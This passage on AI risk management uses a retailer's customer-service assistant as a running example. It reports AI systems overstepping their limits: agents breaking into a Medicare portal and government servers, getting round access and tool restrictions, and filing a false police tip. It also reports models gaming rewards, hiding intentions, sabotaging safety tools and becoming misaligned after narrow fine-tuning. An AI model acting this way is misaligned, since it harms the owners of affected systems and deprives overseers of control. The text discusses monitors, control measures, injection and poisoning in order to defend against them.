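The National Law Review reports that EU data protection authorities, in a joint opinion of January 2026, recommended keeping such processing strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text includes the strict necessity test. The authorities' caution is reasonable, because a file listing applicants' ethnic origin could enable discrimination if it leaked or if a manager consulted it.

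The conditions also make it awkward to keep testing for bias. A provider that deletes the data after correcting a bias needs to collect new data to check whether the bias has returned. The ban on access by other parties seems to make it hard to hire an outside auditor, unless the auditor works with results that contain no personal data. Guidance would help, but Davenport, who convenes the working group drafting the bias standard, listed the old Article 10(5) as "not being standardised currently" in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*.

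### Are unequal outcomes a risk in themselves?

Few people defend a tool that rejects a CV because of the applicant's name, but people disagree about neutral criteria that produce unequal results. US federal policy on this issue has reversed. In April 2025 an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The instruction to remove diversity language from the AI RMF followed in July.

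The order's supporters argue that groups can differ in their results for reasons an employer did not cause, such as schooling. They say a company that fears liability for unequal results will start to balance its selections by race, which wrongs the people who lose a place. The worked example gives this some support, because even a perfect tool would fail the four-fifths rule, and passing it would mean rejecting suitable people from one group or selecting unsuitable people from the other. The US Supreme Court ruled on a similar problem in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). A city had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white candidates had done much better, and the Court ruled that this unlawfully discriminated against those who had passed.

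Supporters of disparate-impact rules reply that intent is hard to prove, and that looking for it makes little sense when a model learned the rule from data. A pattern across thousands of applicants may be the only available evidence. The base rates may also reflect earlier discrimination, as with the managers who overlooked half the good workers in group B. Under US employment law, an employer can defend a practice with unequal results by showing that the job requires it, so the law does not require equal numbers.

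An executive order cannot repeal the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act, so applicants can still bring claims under them regardless of the government's enforcement priorities. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish impact ratios. EU law forbids indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact, unless the employer can objectively justify the practice. A provider that sells in all these places has to measure outcomes by group, whatever the US federal government's policy is.

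An impact ratio of 0.5 is a good reason to look for the cause of the gap, but it does not commit the provider to closing it. The treatment should depend on the cause. If the hiring tool marks applicants down for career breaks, and these turn out not to predict how well people work in a shop, removing the penalty helps women and gives the retailer better staff, which both sides of the argument could accept. If career breaks do predict performance slightly, the retailer has to use its own judgement, rather than a fairness measure, to decide whether that small gain justifies turning away many more women than men.

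## Treating emergent and unintended behaviour

Emergent behaviour can be harder to measure than bias because nobody designed or foresaw it, so a team may not know what to look for. Researchers also use "emergent" for three things: abilities that appear as models grow, broad changes in character after narrow training, and unplanned actions by agents.

### Abilities that appear with scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one example, arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of sums until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then the scores rose sharply. If dangerous skills appear in the same way, tests on one model are a poor guide to what a larger one can do.

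Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the metric. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^10:

| Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
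|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 98% | 81.7% |

The model gets steadily better at getting each digit right, but its score seems to jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the jump largely disappeared.

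The choice of metric probably does not explain every emergent ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) reports that on some tasks, models performed at chance until their general ability to predict text passed a certain point, even under a metric that gives partial credit.

The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in risk management, because a break-in that needs ten correct steps fails if any step goes wrong. The dispute is therefore mostly about forecasting. A developer that measures each step separately may notice the danger early, while one that counts only completed break-ins may record zeros until shortly before the model succeeds.

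### Broad changes after narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied insecure code without disclosing the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it wished for. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The misaligned answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans.

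Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, which seems to have depended on the apparent deception. In another version, the team trained the model to write insecure code only after a trigger. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when the trigger was present, as with a planted backdoor.

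Later experiments reproduced the effect with other models and data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The team then adjusted the model's internal activity towards honesty while it ran. This raised the honesty score above its original level but reduced the rate of misaligned answers only to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so a fix that works on one measure can leave much of the problem in place.

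The damage is also uneven, since the same model may answer one question normally and another alarmingly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could help predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Developers might eventually use this to decide where to test. The team also tried different training schedules, but found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned.

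Researchers had trained all of these models on data chosen for being bad. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) came closer to ordinary development. The team gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding exercises that it could pass by cheating. As IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports, the model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do this. Telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour, though the model still cheated.

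The retailer fine-tuned its email assistant on past exchanges, including three months in which staff refused almost every claim. It is unclear whether unfair refusals could have a similar effect, but it takes little work to ask the assistant a few hundred questions unrelated to refunds, before and after fine-tuning, and compare the answers. A test that covered only refunds would miss this kind of change.

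### Unplanned behaviour by agents

An agent can also behave unexpectedly without any change to its training, by finding a route to its goal that nobody considered. Anthropic has published case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Some agents acted against their users' instructions, for instance to protect another model. Anthropic aims to turn vague worries into specific behaviours that other developers can measure.

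Groups of agents can produce results that no member would produce alone. NIST lists a system's "interactions with other AI systems" among the possible sources of risk. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) describes a simulation of competing shops whose pricing programs learned by trial and error. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. If the retailer and a rival both used such software, each could test its own program thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

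### Looking for risks that have no entry

Each entry in a risk register describes an event, so an organisation cannot write one for a behaviour that nobody has imagined. It can still list a harm with "cause unknown", which helps when the harm depends on a permission the system is known to have, such as paying refunds. The organisation also needs a way to notice other unexpected behaviour and add it to the register quickly.

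Four subcategories of the AI RMF address emergent and unintended behaviour. Measure 3.1 calls for people, methods and documentation to track "existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks", partly by comparing a system's performance in use with what its developers intended. Measure 3.2 covers risks that current techniques cannot measure well. Under Measure 3.3, users can report problems and appeal against outcomes. Manage 2.3 calls for procedures to respond to and recover from previously unknown risks.

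The retailer could have an employee read 50 randomly chosen conversations each week and note anything that fits no existing entry. The employee should know the business well and have no part in running the assistant. Such a reader would notice if the assistant offered a refund to someone who asked only about a delivery date, though an automatic check for policy violations might not flag it. These provisions set no minimum effort, so a company that holds one meeting a year about surprises could report that it has an approach in place.

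### Capability thresholds

Developers of the most capable models use another method for dangerous abilities that may appear as models are scaled up. They name an ability in advance, test for it, and commit to stronger safeguards once a model has it. This method requires them to recognise the ability but not to predict when it will appear.

Anthropic applied its Responsible Scaling Policy this way when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *System Card* (2025) describes the tests that the policy required before release. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had passed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, as a precaution. These made the model's weights harder to steal and its weapons knowledge harder to misuse. The blogger thezvi defends this decision in *Claude 4 You*, arguing that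 a developer that might need the safeguards soon needs them now. This is sensible, because tests can underestimate a model, and a developer that waits for proof may get it only when a criminal misuses the model.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains a similar scheme. The code is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Signatories define tiers of risk, mainly by capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. They estimate when a future model will pass the highest tier their existing models have reached. They leave a safety margin and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable.

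The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. As with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, each provider largely sets its own levels of acceptable risk.

Thresholds work only for abilities that someone has thought to name. They also do little about a harmless ability that a model uses in the wrong place. Almost any model can fill in a web form, for example, and no developer would treat that as a dangerous capability.

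### Staged release, permissions and stopping

A staged release gives a system to a few users first, so that unexpected behaviour does less damage. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months. The retailer could let its assistant answer 5% of customers' emails before it answers them all.

A pilot has to be large to reveal rare behaviour. Suppose the assistant does something harmful once in every 10,000 emails. The retailer receives 100,000 emails a year, so it should expect about ten such events. A pilot of 5,000 emails has a 39% chance of including at least one. The retailer would need about 30,000 emails for a 95% chance, and someone would still have to recognise the event. Customers in a pilot may also behave differently from those in the Christmas rush.

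Limits on permissions don't depend on luck, so they suit unknown behaviour as well as prompt injection. But agents are useful because they choose their own methods, and every restriction removes some good methods along with the bad.

Finally, somebody must be able to stop the system. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state, for instance with a "stop" button. Reaching a safe state takes some planning. If the retailer cuts off its assistant halfway through a return, the customer may have a refund and an order that still shows as unpaid, and staff have to take over the waiting emails.

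People are often too slow to stop an agent that takes several actions a second. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier that monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This only works if the classifier recognises the behaviour, and two sets of events in 2026 show how wide a range of behaviour it may need to recognise.

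### Anthropic's report of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models on real systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

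Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model submitted a false tip through a sensitive form on a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders. The system marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little time, but the police called the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

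Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). This is risk avoidance in ISO's sense, but tests without the live web reveal less about how a model will behave on it.

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than earlier incidents in which its models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In its September assessment of those incidents, Anthropic called the models' actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve their assigned exercises, did not hide evidence and did not coordinate with other agents. However, when Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos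 5 still attacked them. A developer should therefore not rely on a model to stop when it has evidence that a test is affecting real systems.

The false tip also shows the limits of the other treatments. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that Anthropic had released under its less strict safeguards, so the tip had nothing to do with a capability threshold. The model had legitimate access to the web, and a classifier that looks for escapes and unexpected connections would probably not have flagged the tip. A ban on submitting forms would have been the most useful control, and someone could have added it if they had thought about what "example tasks" might mean on a police website.

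### The Medicare breach

The second case began on 19 June 2026, when OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and broke in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament:

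| Date | Event | Days since breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

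OpenAI told the agency that the agent had used the public reporting page to run commands on the server. The agent read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or passwords.

Detection took the longest. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". That volume explains why nobody had read the transcript in June, but the late discovery also suggests that no monitor raised an alarm that anyone acted on. The failed attempt on the first institute's data was a warning, and a system that stopped the agent then would have prevented the breach.

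The next 29 days are harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew. The EU code of practice gives signatories five days to send the EU's AI Office an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. On that timetable, a report would have been due on 17 August. But the code did not cover notice to Services Australia, and OpenAI eventually sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public.

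The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive he was disappointed by the late disclosure of the Medicare hack, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). The hack may also have affected three other government systems. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), announced stronger safeguards and offered to help Australia strengthen its cyber defences. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then set out new internal measures against rogue agents before a parliamentary committee (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Services Australia worked on securing the portal. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

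### The key practices of October 2026

Google and Meta disclosed similar escapes from testing that summer. In October, NIST, NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded with voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes their emphasis on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The agent in the Medicare case fits that description. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a separate report on the wider subject of general incident management.

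The document defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures". The operator must have imposed these limits to define the task or to ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A near-miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

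Under this definition, the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas in a cybersecurity incident a system or its information is the target. The Medicare breach was probably both. An agent could cause a control incident without attacking any computer, for example by making an unauthorised payment.

The false police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks and perform them, so the submission broke at most an implicit rule, and people can disagree about whether a single tip caught by a spam filter is "significant". Prompt injections fall outside the definition because an attacker supplied the instruction. If the retailer's assistant starts paying false refunds, nobody will know in the first hour whether the cause is hidden text or behaviour learned in training. The retailer needs one response that covers both and can classify the incident afterwards.

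The ten practices fall into five stages. The last column applies them to the Medicare case:

| Stage | Practice | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | A gateway blocks commands sent through the public page |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Staff have rehearsed a breach of a foreign government's system |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | The failed attempt on the first institute raises an alarm |
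| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Staged break-ins show whether the alarm works |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Complete logs show quickly what the agent read |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | The agent loses network access within seconds |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Similar research tasks wait until the new controls pass a test |
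| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | OpenAI phones the agency's security team in August |
| Report | 9. Notify government | National cyber officials hear at the same time |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | OpenAI and the government agree when to announce the breach |

The first practice, which is the most detailed, includes least privilege, disposable infrastructure for each run, clear written limits on the task, and restrictions on any channel through which agents could copy a model or coordinate without permission. Network access should go through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted sites where possible. Such a list might not have helped in the Medicare case, because a public statistics portal is a natural place to research medical spending, so the gateway would have had to examine what the agent sent there.

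The document also tells developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This change of assumption is useful because testers who expect break-ins will build the test environment differently, instead of treating each one as a freak event to investigate afterwards.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that the leading companies do almost exactly that, because people cannot read so much data. Both positions are reasonable. With billions of runs to check, companies have little choice but to use AI for the first pass, but people can still review what the monitors flag, read a random sample of the rest,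 and set fixed limits that no monitor can waive. The guidance also calls for executives to decide personally whether to pause or restart a project once they know the risks, and for independent auditors to check the controls.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly fair because, although Practice 8 concerns affected parties and another provision asks developers to open a channel for outside reports, all of it is voluntary and depends on the developer noticing first. Services Australia could not have applied most of the ten practices because it did not know an agent had entered its portal.

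The retailer could be in the same position, because other companies' agents can reach its website. It cannot control how those companies test their models, but it can publish a security contact, have someone read the messages seven days a week, and keep its server logs for longer than the 83 days OpenAI took to write.

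## Choosing controls and accepting residual risk: a worked risk register

The retailer now has several possible treatments for each risk but cannot afford them all. It has to choose a set of controls, estimate the risk that remains, and find someone with the authority to accept that risk.

### From a treatment to a set of controls

A treatment option such as "change the consequences" must be turned into specific controls before anyone can build or test it. For false refunds, the retailer might limit each payment, check that the sender placed the order, and set an alarm for unexpected rises in refunds. Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard for AI, prescribes an order for this work. Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained* says that the organisation first determines the controls its chosen treatments need, then compares them with the list in the standard's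 Annex A.

A team that starts from the list instead will probably look for something to show under each heading, and Annex A has no heading for refund limits. The later comparison still helps catch omissions. For example, the retailer might notice that it had no plan for when its provider withdraws the model.

The organisation records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it uses, the ones it leaves out, and its reasons. *ISO 42001 Controls*, a guide by the compliance company Konfirmity, stresses that Annex A is a reference set and that organisations don't have to implement all of it. A retailer that used the provider's model without further training could leave out controls on preparing training data. Some companies adopt the whole list anyway, as the Cloud Security Alliance reports StackAware did. Adopting every control is easy to defend to an auditor, but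 it does not establish that the controls suit the company's risks.

The statement also leaves out how strong a control is. "Refund limit: applies" would be equally true of a €100 limit and a €100,000 limit, so the figure has to go in the risk register.

### Four catalogues of controls

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 is the broadest of the four main catalogues. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls under nine objectives, and Annex B gives guidance on implementing them. According to *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for language-model applications, the controls cover policy, roles, impact assessment, the life cycle, data, transparency and relationships with other companies. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) points out that the standard assigns no technical security levels to a system's components.

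The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is more specific about security. Its standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), sets out 13 principles over five phases: secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Each principle contains provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The standard's April 2025 forerunner also had 13 principles, divided into 72 smaller ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. Most provisions apply to "developers", "system operators" or both. The retailer is a system operator, and it also counts as a developer because it adapted the model with its own emails.

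National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the Estonian body EVS, lists no EU directive or regulation beside the standard, so following the standard does not seem to give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (IR 8596; Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) adapts the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Its three aims are securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The preliminary draft ranked the framework's outcomes from 1 (high priority) to 3 (foundational). After more than 1,400 comments, NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) proposed dropping the ranks because priorities differ between sectors and would soon go out of date. Both reasons are sound,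 but a small retailer would lose its only indication of where to start.

Commenters also disliked the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft uses where AI changes nothing important. For example, a company encrypts a model's weights the same way as other stored data. A hurried reader could take the phrase to mean no action is needed. NIST prefers to replace it with a statement that it identified no AI-specific considerations for the cybersecurity programme.

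The overlays for SP 800-53, now called COSIS, may eventually be the most detailed catalogue, but they are the furthest from completion. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay can select controls from SP 800-53, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that SP 800-53 leaves open. In January 2026, NIST (2026) published an annotated outline of one overlay, on predictive AI. It covers forecasting when machines need maintenance and screening job applicants. The screening workflow would suit the tool that ranks applicants for shop jobs.

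To write an overlay, NIST matches the attacks in its taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls, notes which controls an organisation should already have, and adapts the selection to the use case. In the outline, for instance, NIST adapts the vulnerability scanning control to require scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. The retailer can copy this schedule almost word for word into its register as a review trigger.

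The work is running late. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the target to the quarter ending in June 2026. When NIST last updated the project page, on 20 October, the outline was still the newest document there. The volume on agents, which the retailer needs, is planned last, and NIST expects to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

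| Catalogue | Level of detail | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A | 38 organisational controls | AI in general, including effects on people | Published December 2023 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | 13 principles, divided into provisions | Security | Published December 2025 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Desired outcomes, with notes on AI | Security | Preliminary draft of December 2025; NIST is reviewing comments |
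| SP 800-53 overlays (COSIS) | Individual controls, with settings and related attacks | Security | Outline for predictive AI only |

Both NIST projects assume that the organisation already runs a cybersecurity programme. The overlays also assume that it has a full set of controls for a "moderate impact" system, a US federal category. A small company that implemented only the AI-specific items could therefore protect its model but still lack basic controls such as backups.

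### One control in all four catalogues

Suppose the retailer wants a control on untrusted input, meaning any text that a stranger can put in front of the assistant. The catalogues differ greatly in how far they help:

| Catalogue | What it offers on untrusted input | What the retailer still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, Annex A | No subject area of its own; data and life-cycle controls come closest | Whether to have such a control at all |
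| Cyber AI Profile | An instruction to secure AI systems from "adversarial inputs" | Which measures to use |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | A requirement to apply "checks and sanitisation" to data and inputs | Which checks, and how many attacks may get through |
| SP 800-53 overlays | Input validation, and a limit to trusted sources and approved formats | All the details, since the outline gives only the titles |

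ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating inputs to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. That is feasible for inputs with a known form, such as dates and order numbers, but an email has no such form.

A related control in the NIST outline, on detecting unauthorised commands, has the same difficulty. It recommends examining inputs for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This may work for a predictive model, whose inputs are mostly measurements or form fields. For a language model, it repeats the comparison that David C of the UK's cyber security centre warned against, so NIST should not reuse the wording in the overlay for agents.

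The retailer can't limit input to trusted sources, because anyone can write to its inbox. Accepting only approved formats is more promising. The retailer could take refund claims through a web form with an order number and a menu of reasons, and send free text to its staff. This would reduce the attack surface but make the assistant less useful.

The catalogues are clearer about permissions. ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risk of each. The NIST outline applies least privilege to AI agents as well as people, and suggests separate identities for separate services. But no catalogue gives a refund limit or a tolerable rate of successful injections. The retailer has to set those itself, for example: "Before each release, an outside tester sends 500 new hostile emails, and no more than five produce a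 false refund."

### The register

The register below has one row for each kind of risk. Its figures, job titles and limits are invented, except for the 100,000 emails a year used earlier, on which the last row is based. A real register for this assistant would have dozens of rows, including one for the case where a customer's violent former partner asks for her address.

| Risk and scenario | Estimate before treatment | Owner | Controls | Residual risk | Acceptance | Review trigger |
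|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning: an employee plants a trigger phrase in the training emails, and accomplices use it to get refunds | 1% to 10% chance a year; €30,000 lost before anyone notices | Head of data | Second person approves training emails; dated copies of the model; refund limits | 1% to 10% chance a year; €3,000 lost | Finance director, for a year | Any new fine-tuning; a fraud case involving staff |
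| Prompt injection: hidden text in an email triggers refunds for five orders | €5,000 a month | Head of customer service | Email filter; refund limits | €40 a month, or €200 if attackers beat the filter | Finance director, for six months | New model or tool; failed monthly test; two false refunds in a month |
| Bias: customers with imperfect English get fewer refunds for the same complaint | Refund rate 4 percentage points lower | Head of customer service | Corrected training emails; an employee reviews refusals; paired tests | Refund rate 1 point lower | Chief executive, after legal advice, for six months | New model; a gap above 1 point; a pattern in complaints |
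| Emergent behaviour: the assistant pays refunds for a reason nobody foresaw | Likelihood unknown; up to €57,000 an hour | Head of IT | Refund limits; alarm on unusual totals; someone on call to cut off payments | Likelihood unknown; up to €2,300 an hour | Board, for six months | Any unexplained payment; new permission |

The residual figure in the poisoning row is not reduced to account for the second approver. Checking the training emails probably makes an attack less likely, but nobody has measured by how much, and a register that lowers the likelihood for every plausible control will soon show almost no risk. The refund limits do reduce the residual figure because the retailer can test them.

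For emergent behaviour, the retailer cannot estimate a likelihood, so it estimates how fast the assistant could lose money. The 100,000 emails a year average about 11.4 an hour. If each led to a €5,000 refund, the loss would be about €57,000 an hour. Limiting refunds to €200 per email would reduce that to about €2,300. With that limit, if the person on call needs up to four hours to respond, the retailer should be able to bear a loss of about €9,000, a figure its board can discuss without knowing how often the event will happen.

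### The injection row in figures

The retailer estimates its monthly loss from prompt injection by multiplying three numbers:

expected loss = hostile emails × success rate × loss per success

Suppose the assistant receives 20 hostile emails a month, 5% succeed, and each success costs €5,000, the price of five expensive orders. The average loss is then €5,000 a month, from one successful attack. A filter could reduce the success rate to 1%. Narrower permissions that limit the assistant to two €100 refunds per email would reduce the loss per success to €200.

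| Controls | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected loss a month | Expected loss if success returns to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | €5,000 | €5,000 | €5,000 |
| Filter | 1% | €5,000 | €1,000 | €5,000 |
| Narrower permissions | 5% | €200 | €200 | €200 |
| Both | 1% | €200 | €40 | €200 |

The last column matters because attackers adapt. Once they find wording that passes the filter, a retailer that relied on the filter alone is as exposed as it was without it, while the permissions work as well as before. The finance director should therefore accept the injection risk on the basis of €200 a month, and treat €40 as the loss while the filter works.

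The value of a control also depends on what is already in place. The filter saves €4,000 a month by itself, but only €160 when added to the narrower permissions. ETSI tells operators to weigh the cost of a control against their risk tolerance, and if the filter cost €500 a month, the €160 saved in the refund scenario would not justify buying it. It might still be worth buying, because it could also stop an email that makes the assistant reveal another customer's address, which refund limits would not prevent. The retailer should add up a control's benefits across every row it affects before rejecting it.

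Narrower permissions limit the loss from each email but not the number of emails. If a thief automates the attack and sends 1,000 emails a month, a 5% success rate produces 50 false refunds, costing €10,000. The alarm in the last row of the register therefore belongs in the injection row as well.

Waiting for actual losses is a slow way to discover that the filter has stopped working. At a 5% success rate, 20 hostile emails a month would produce two or more false refunds in only about 26% of months, so the two-refund trigger would take almost four months on average to fire. A monthly test with 200 new hostile emails is much faster. It should produce about two successes if the filter still works and about ten if it does not, provided that the tester keeps inventing attacks as good as the thieves'.

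### Why the bias row has no money figure

The same arithmetic gives an absurd answer for bias. Suppose 10,000 customers a year write in imperfect English to claim a refund, and the assistant refunds them 4 percentage points less often than other customers with the same complaints. If the average refund is €50, the assistant wrongly refuses 400 people a year, who lose €20,000 in total. The retailer keeps that money, so a register of its own losses would show the unfairness as income.

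The team could subtract the cost of lawsuits and lost customers, but few people sue over €50. Counting the customers' €20,000 as the loss would be better, but it would still leave out the insult of unequal treatment, and someone could then offset the sum against savings elsewhere. If the assistant saves €100,000 a year in wages, a single total would make the unfairness look well worth it.

Companies have good reasons to want comparable figures. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a NIST draft, explains the value of feeding registers for individual systems into a risk profile for the whole enterprise. NIST says the draft should help organisations express technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can divide money between competing risks. The bias row can be expressed in mission and reputational terms, but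 both still describe effects on the company. The register should therefore keep the rate and the number of people affected beside any such summary.

If the retailer tests 400 pairs of complaints that differ only in their English, a gap of one percentage point in the rate is four complaints, too few to rule out chance. With 2,000 pairs, the same gap is 20 complaints, which is easier to interpret. According to the NIST outline, small configuration changes can introduce bias, so the retailer has good reason to repeat the paired test after each change.

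### Insurance and indemnities

An organisation can pass some of a financial loss to another company. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that StackAware transferred part of its copyright risk to OpenAI through an indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal costs. StackAware also reduced the risk of leaking sensitive information by opting out of having its data used for training, and accepted a marginal risk that depended on OpenAI's conduct. The retailer should check what its provider's indemnity covers, since a copyright indemnity would not cover false refunds.

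Insurance suits rare, large losses. Suppose a policy has an excess of €1,000, so the retailer pays the first €1,000 of each loss. With no other controls, the insurer would pay €4,000 of each €5,000 false refund, or about €4,000 a month, and an insurer expecting these claims would charge more than that. With the narrower permissions, no single false refund reaches the excess, so the insurer pays nothing. The policy could still help if a faulty update affected thousands of customers at once.

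The policy's wording matters more than its title. A general policy may exclude losses caused by AI, and one that covers theft may not cover a payment that the retailer's own system made in the normal way. An insurer may also refuse a claim if the retailer described controls that it did not operate, so the register may become evidence. Insurance would not help a customer whose address the assistant had disclosed.

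### Who may accept what remains

ETSI warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even after an organisation applies controls. A named person must accept that risk for a limited time. In the register, the person who accepts a risk is never its owner. The head of customer service runs the assistant and gets the credit for quick replies, so she has a reason to find the remaining risk tolerable.

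Whoever accepts a financial risk should control a budget large enough to absorb the losses. The finance director can accept losses of €200 a month from prompt injection. The board accepts the risk from unforeseen behaviour because nobody knows how likely it is and the possible loss depends on how fast staff respond.

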